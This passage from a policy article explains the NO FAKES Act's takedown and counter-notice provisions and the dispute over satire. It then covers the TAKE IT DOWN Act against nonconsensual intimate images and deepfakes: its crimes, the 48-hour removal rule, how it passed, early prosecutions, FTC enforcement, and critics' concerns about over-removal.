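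A poster who thought the removal was a mistake could send a counter-notice with a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary. The poster would also have to give contact details, explain under penalty of perjury why the material was lawful, and agree to accept a lawsuit in federal court. The platform could restore the material after at least 14 days unless the complainant had sued.

NO FAKES would not require the platform to restore the material, though, and sets no deadline for doing so. Existing copyright law has a similar process, but it accepts electronic signatures on counter-notices, and a platform that wants full protection from its own user's claims has to restore the material within 14 business days.

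Under the bill, anyone who knowingly lied in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applied would count as lying. The same penalty would apply to counter-notices, so it could also deter posters who were unsure of their rights.

### The dispute over satire

The bill exempts news, public affairs and sports reporting if the replica is relevant to the story. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. Another exception covers "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" consistent with the public interest. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

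The Motion Picture Association, whose members make many films about real people, praised the 2024 version's safeguards for biopics, docudramas, parody and satire. Its endorsement has some value because studios would be obvious targets for lawsuits. But studios have lawyers and usually control how their films are released, unlike someone posting a joke on YouTube.

The EFF still opposes the NO FAKES Act. Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The EFF also signed a letter asking the Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill in its current form. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has also opposed the bill as a threat to lawful expression.

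A comedian might post a realistic AI video of a senator singing about a failed bill, and the senator's office might send the platform a notice. A court would probably find that the video was satire, but the platform would have to decide whether to remove it long before any court ruled. Removing the video would lose the platform one post, while keeping it up could leave the platform owing $25,000 or more if a court later found that it wasn't satire.

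The bill would limit a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That limit doesn't help a platform here, because the video clearly is a replica. The bill has no similar protection for a platform that reasonably believed a replica was satire.

The comedian could send a counter-notice, but the video would be at least two weeks old by the time it returned, if it ever did. The senator's office could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the comedian. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first considering whether the video was satire.

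The sponsors reply that the exceptions protect legitimate speech and that the new counter-notice protects it further. They are mostly right about what would happen in court, but the critics have the better argument about platforms, because the bill gives companies a strong reason to remove material and little reason to restore it. Requiring platforms to restore material after an unchallenged counter-notice, and dropping the notary requirement, would fix much of this problem without weakening anyone's claim against a scammer.

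### Through committee, then blocked on the Senate floor

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the companion bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla brought up the bill's demands on digital platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

Salazar called the vote "a major step forward" in her office's *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The title slightly overstates her role, because she leads the House version and the bill that advanced was Coons's.

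On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. He said it wasn't ready and asked whether it could apply to satire from The Onion or AI images like those Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech and described it as a tool against online scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", pointing to its hearings, technical work and committee approval.

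Cruz's question about The Onion is fair, though the satire exception partly addresses it. Speech may not have been his only reason for objecting. Raw Story describes a long feud between him and Blackburn over how to regulate AI, including a failed attempt to combine NO FAKES with limits on state AI laws and rules on children's online safety. Cruz, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, told Blackburn he was happy to work with her but objected "at least as of now".

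Salazar's own bill has made less progress. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the bill's May 20 referral to the House Judiciary Committee as its last action. Even if Cruz dropped his objection, the House would have to act before this Congress ends in January.

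## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and her part in it

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires websites to remove those images within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Salazar was its lead sponsor in the House, but the bill that became law was Senator Ted Cruz's.

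### The problem

Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make deepfake images of her. Francesca Mani was one of the girls in the Westfield, New Jersey, case that Salazar had cited in her No AI FRAUD Act. In both cases, which date from October 2023, classmates took public photos from the girls' social media profiles and ran them through "nudify" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, as the law professor Jess Miers recounts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*. Berry and Mani both campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

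Existing law gave victims like them little help. Nearly every state had a law against nonconsensual intimate imagery, but only 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. A 2022 law let victims sue in federal court, but suing was slow and expensive, victims often didn't know whom to sue, and it was unclear whether the law covered fakes. Victims also struggled to get websites to remove the images. Cruz has said that Snapchat left the fakes of Berry up for months.

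### The crime

For an image of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and either meant to cause harm or caused it. They also have to prove that what it shows is not a matter of public concern and that the person shown had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. If the image is real, the defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that the person expected privacy, and if it is fake, the person must not have consented to its publication.

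For an image of a minor, prosecutors only need to prove that the defendant knowingly published it to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The Act leaves out child sexual abuse material, which other federal laws cover.

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, so an obvious cartoon would not qualify. Making a fake and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act, but threatening to publish it can be. Under the Act, agreeing to an intimate photo, or sending one to somebody, is also not consent to its publication.

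| Offense | Maximum prison term, adult victim | Maximum prison term, minor victim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a fake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |

Judges can also impose fines. They must order people convicted of publishing such images to pay restitution and give up any proceeds and the equipment they used.

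### From complaint to removal

If a student complains about a fake nude of herself on a social media site, the site has to deal with her complaint because it is open to the public and mainly hosts what its users post. Email and broadband providers do not have this duty. Nor do sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves, unless nonconsensual intimate imagery is part of their regular business.

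To have an intimate image removed under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the person shown in it sends the site a written request, signed by hand or electronically. The request must include contact details, enough information to find the image, such as a link, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without their consent. They don't need a notary, a police report or an account on the site, and someone they authorize can file for them.

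The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the law, advises platforms to give each request a number and tell the person who sent it what they decided. The site must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 9 a.m. on Wednesday. By then it must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about, without making her report each one. A cropped or edited version might not count as identical, so she might have to report it separately.

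The FTC also suggests that platforms keep a digital fingerprint of the image to stop people from uploading it again, and share the fingerprint with StopNCII.org so that other sites can block it too. The Act doesn't require either step.

If a site hasn't removed an image within 48 hours of a victim's valid request, the victim can report the site to the FTC. The agency can't remove the image itself, but it can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not let the victim sue the site.

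A platform fighting a penalty would have some arguments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The law's criminal provisions list real images and "digital forgeries" separately, but its removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. That argument seems weak because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. Section 230 could be a bigger obstacle to a penalty, since the Act doesn't specify whether its removal rule overrides that law's protection for platforms.

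### How it passed

Salazar was involved from the start. A draft of her version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024), is dated June 17, 2024, the day before Cruz introduced the Senate bill. The date suggests that the two offices were working together, but it doesn't show that she wrote the bill first. She introduced the House bill on July 10 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Madeleine Dean, according to Ripon Advance's *New bill from Salazar, Pfluger, Buchanan takes aim at revenge porn*.

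The Senate passed Cruz's bill on December 3, 2024, but the House never voted on it, and it expired a month later.

Cruz and Salazar tried again in January 2025. Cruz introduced S. 146, and Salazar introduced H.R. 633 on January 22. The Senate passed S. 146 by unanimous consent on February 13. In March, Cruz and Salazar hosted a roundtable on Capitol Hill where Melania Trump and several victims urged the House to act. The president told Congress the next day that he looked forward to signing the bill.

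The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved H.R. 633 by 49 to 1 on April 8. Democrats had tried to add the Kids Online Safety Act and language to reinstate two Democratic FTC commissioners whom Trump had fired. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of "categorically refusing" to amend the bill, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025). The chairman, Brett Guthrie, said keeping to the Senate's text would allow a quick floor vote.

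That decision also meant that S. 146 would become law instead of H.R. 633, which went no further. On April 28 the House passed S. 146 by 409 to 2, with only Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison opposed. Because the House had not changed the bill, it went straight to the president.

### Who deserves the credit

Cruz wrote the bill that became law, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar led it with him. Salazar was the lead House Republican on the effort and sponsored the companion bill in two successive Congresses. Dean was her main Democratic partner.

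It's hard to say how much difference Salazar made. The bill passed the House 409 to 2, so it would probably have passed with another House sponsor. But the same proposal had died there a few months earlier without a vote, so someone had to get it to the floor, and the roundtable must have helped. Cruz thanked her by name when the House passed it, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, called her leadership "instrumental".

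At the signing, Salazar called the law "my TAKE IT DOWN Act", and her office's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Officially Signed into Law by President Trump* (2025) counts it as the ninth piece of legislation she sponsored to become law. She sponsored a version of it, but not the one Trump signed. The count also looks generous because the office describes two of the other eight as "implemented by the Biden Administration", which is not the same as enacted. Salazar also said that victims had real legal protection "for the first time", which overlooks the state laws and the 2022 right to sue.

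Her campaign site is more careful. Its page *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* credits her with introducing "the House version" and helping to move it forward, but then says "the bill" passed the House and became law without explaining that this was the Senate's bill. Sen. Klobuchar's office, by contrast, understated Salazar's role by leaving her out of its announcement.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The criminal part of the law took effect immediately. On April 7, 2026, James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nudes, and sent fake sexual videos of one of them to her co-workers. Prosecutors believed he was the first person convicted under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated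 obscene material*.

A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that sentence is probably for his other crimes, since the Act allows at most two years for publishing a fake of an adult and three for one of a minor. His harassment also began in December 2024, five months before the Act became law. But the Act filled a gap, because Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes.

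Other offenders may be harder to catch than Strahler, who targeted women he knew, threatened them by phone, and admitted to local police that he had sent the material. Experts warn that such prosecutions are getting harder, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

In June 2026 federal authorities seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published fake sexual images of famous women. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Act. French police had arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of helping to run CFake. Investigators there counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). CFake was a far bigger operation than Strahler's, so the seizure may have reduced the supply of fakes more than his conviction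 did.

### Enforcement against platforms

Platforms had a year to prepare, and their duties began on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and had already sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X.

That day Salazar, Klobuchar, Cruz and Dean wrote to the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson (Salazar's office, *Salazar, Klobuchar, Cruz, Dean Request Information*, 2026). They asked for a briefing on how the agency was handling complaints, what resources it had for investigations and lawsuits, what problems it was seeing among platforms, and whether it needed more money or powers. The questions were sensible because victims depend entirely on the FTC to enforce the 48-hour rule.

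The FTC soon warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they seemed to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removals, though it said this was not a formal finding. The warnings could have only a limited effect, because the Act requires these companies to remove published images but doesn't ban the tools.

NCOSE, an anti-pornography group that lobbied for the law, cites the letters, the seizures and Strahler's conviction in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* as evidence that the government is enforcing it. This is true of the criminal part, but letters are a fairly weak form of enforcement. In late September the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and there is no sign so far that it has sued or fined a platform under the Act.

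### The risk of removing too much

Critics mostly accept the criminal part of the law and object to the removal rule. Miers calls nonconsensual intimate imagery a serious harm but also calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The EFF warned before the House vote that powerful people who dislike something online would use the rule to pressure websites into removing it. Trump had given critics an example in his March speech, when he said he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online.

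The Act has no counter-notice process, so a person whose post is removed has no right under it to ask for the post back. It also sets no penalty for a false removal request. Removal is usually the safer choice for a platform, as it is under NO FAKES, because the Act protects a platform from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith and the image appeared to be unlawful, while a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a large penalty.

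The removal rule is also broader than the crime. People who share a nude photo of a politician as evidence in a scandal would not be committing a crime if the photo was a matter of public concern. The removal rule has no such exception, so the politician could still demand that a platform take the photo down.

The sponsors reply that the law is narrow and covers fakes only if they look real to a reasonable person. In endorsements collected by Sen. Capito's office (2024), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said the bill "strikes the appropriate balance". Meta, Google, TikTok and X also supported it, although they would have to comply with it. These are good answers to objections about the criminal provisions, and courts in six states have upheld similar laws. They do little to answer the complaint about removals, which platforms have to decide on within two days without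 hearing from the person who posted the image.

Speed matters more here than in most disputes about online speech, since a fake nude can spread through a school in an afternoon. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, let people appeal while the image stays down, and penalize those who knowingly file false requests. The NO FAKES Act would include both safeguards for digital replicas, though its appeal process is weak. Even so, Cruz blocked that bill, partly over free speech.

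The first months have produced little evidence either way. It is mildly reassuring that no prominent case of a politician or company abusing the rule has emerged. But the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, or to tell users why they removed a post, so many wrongful removals could go unnoticed.
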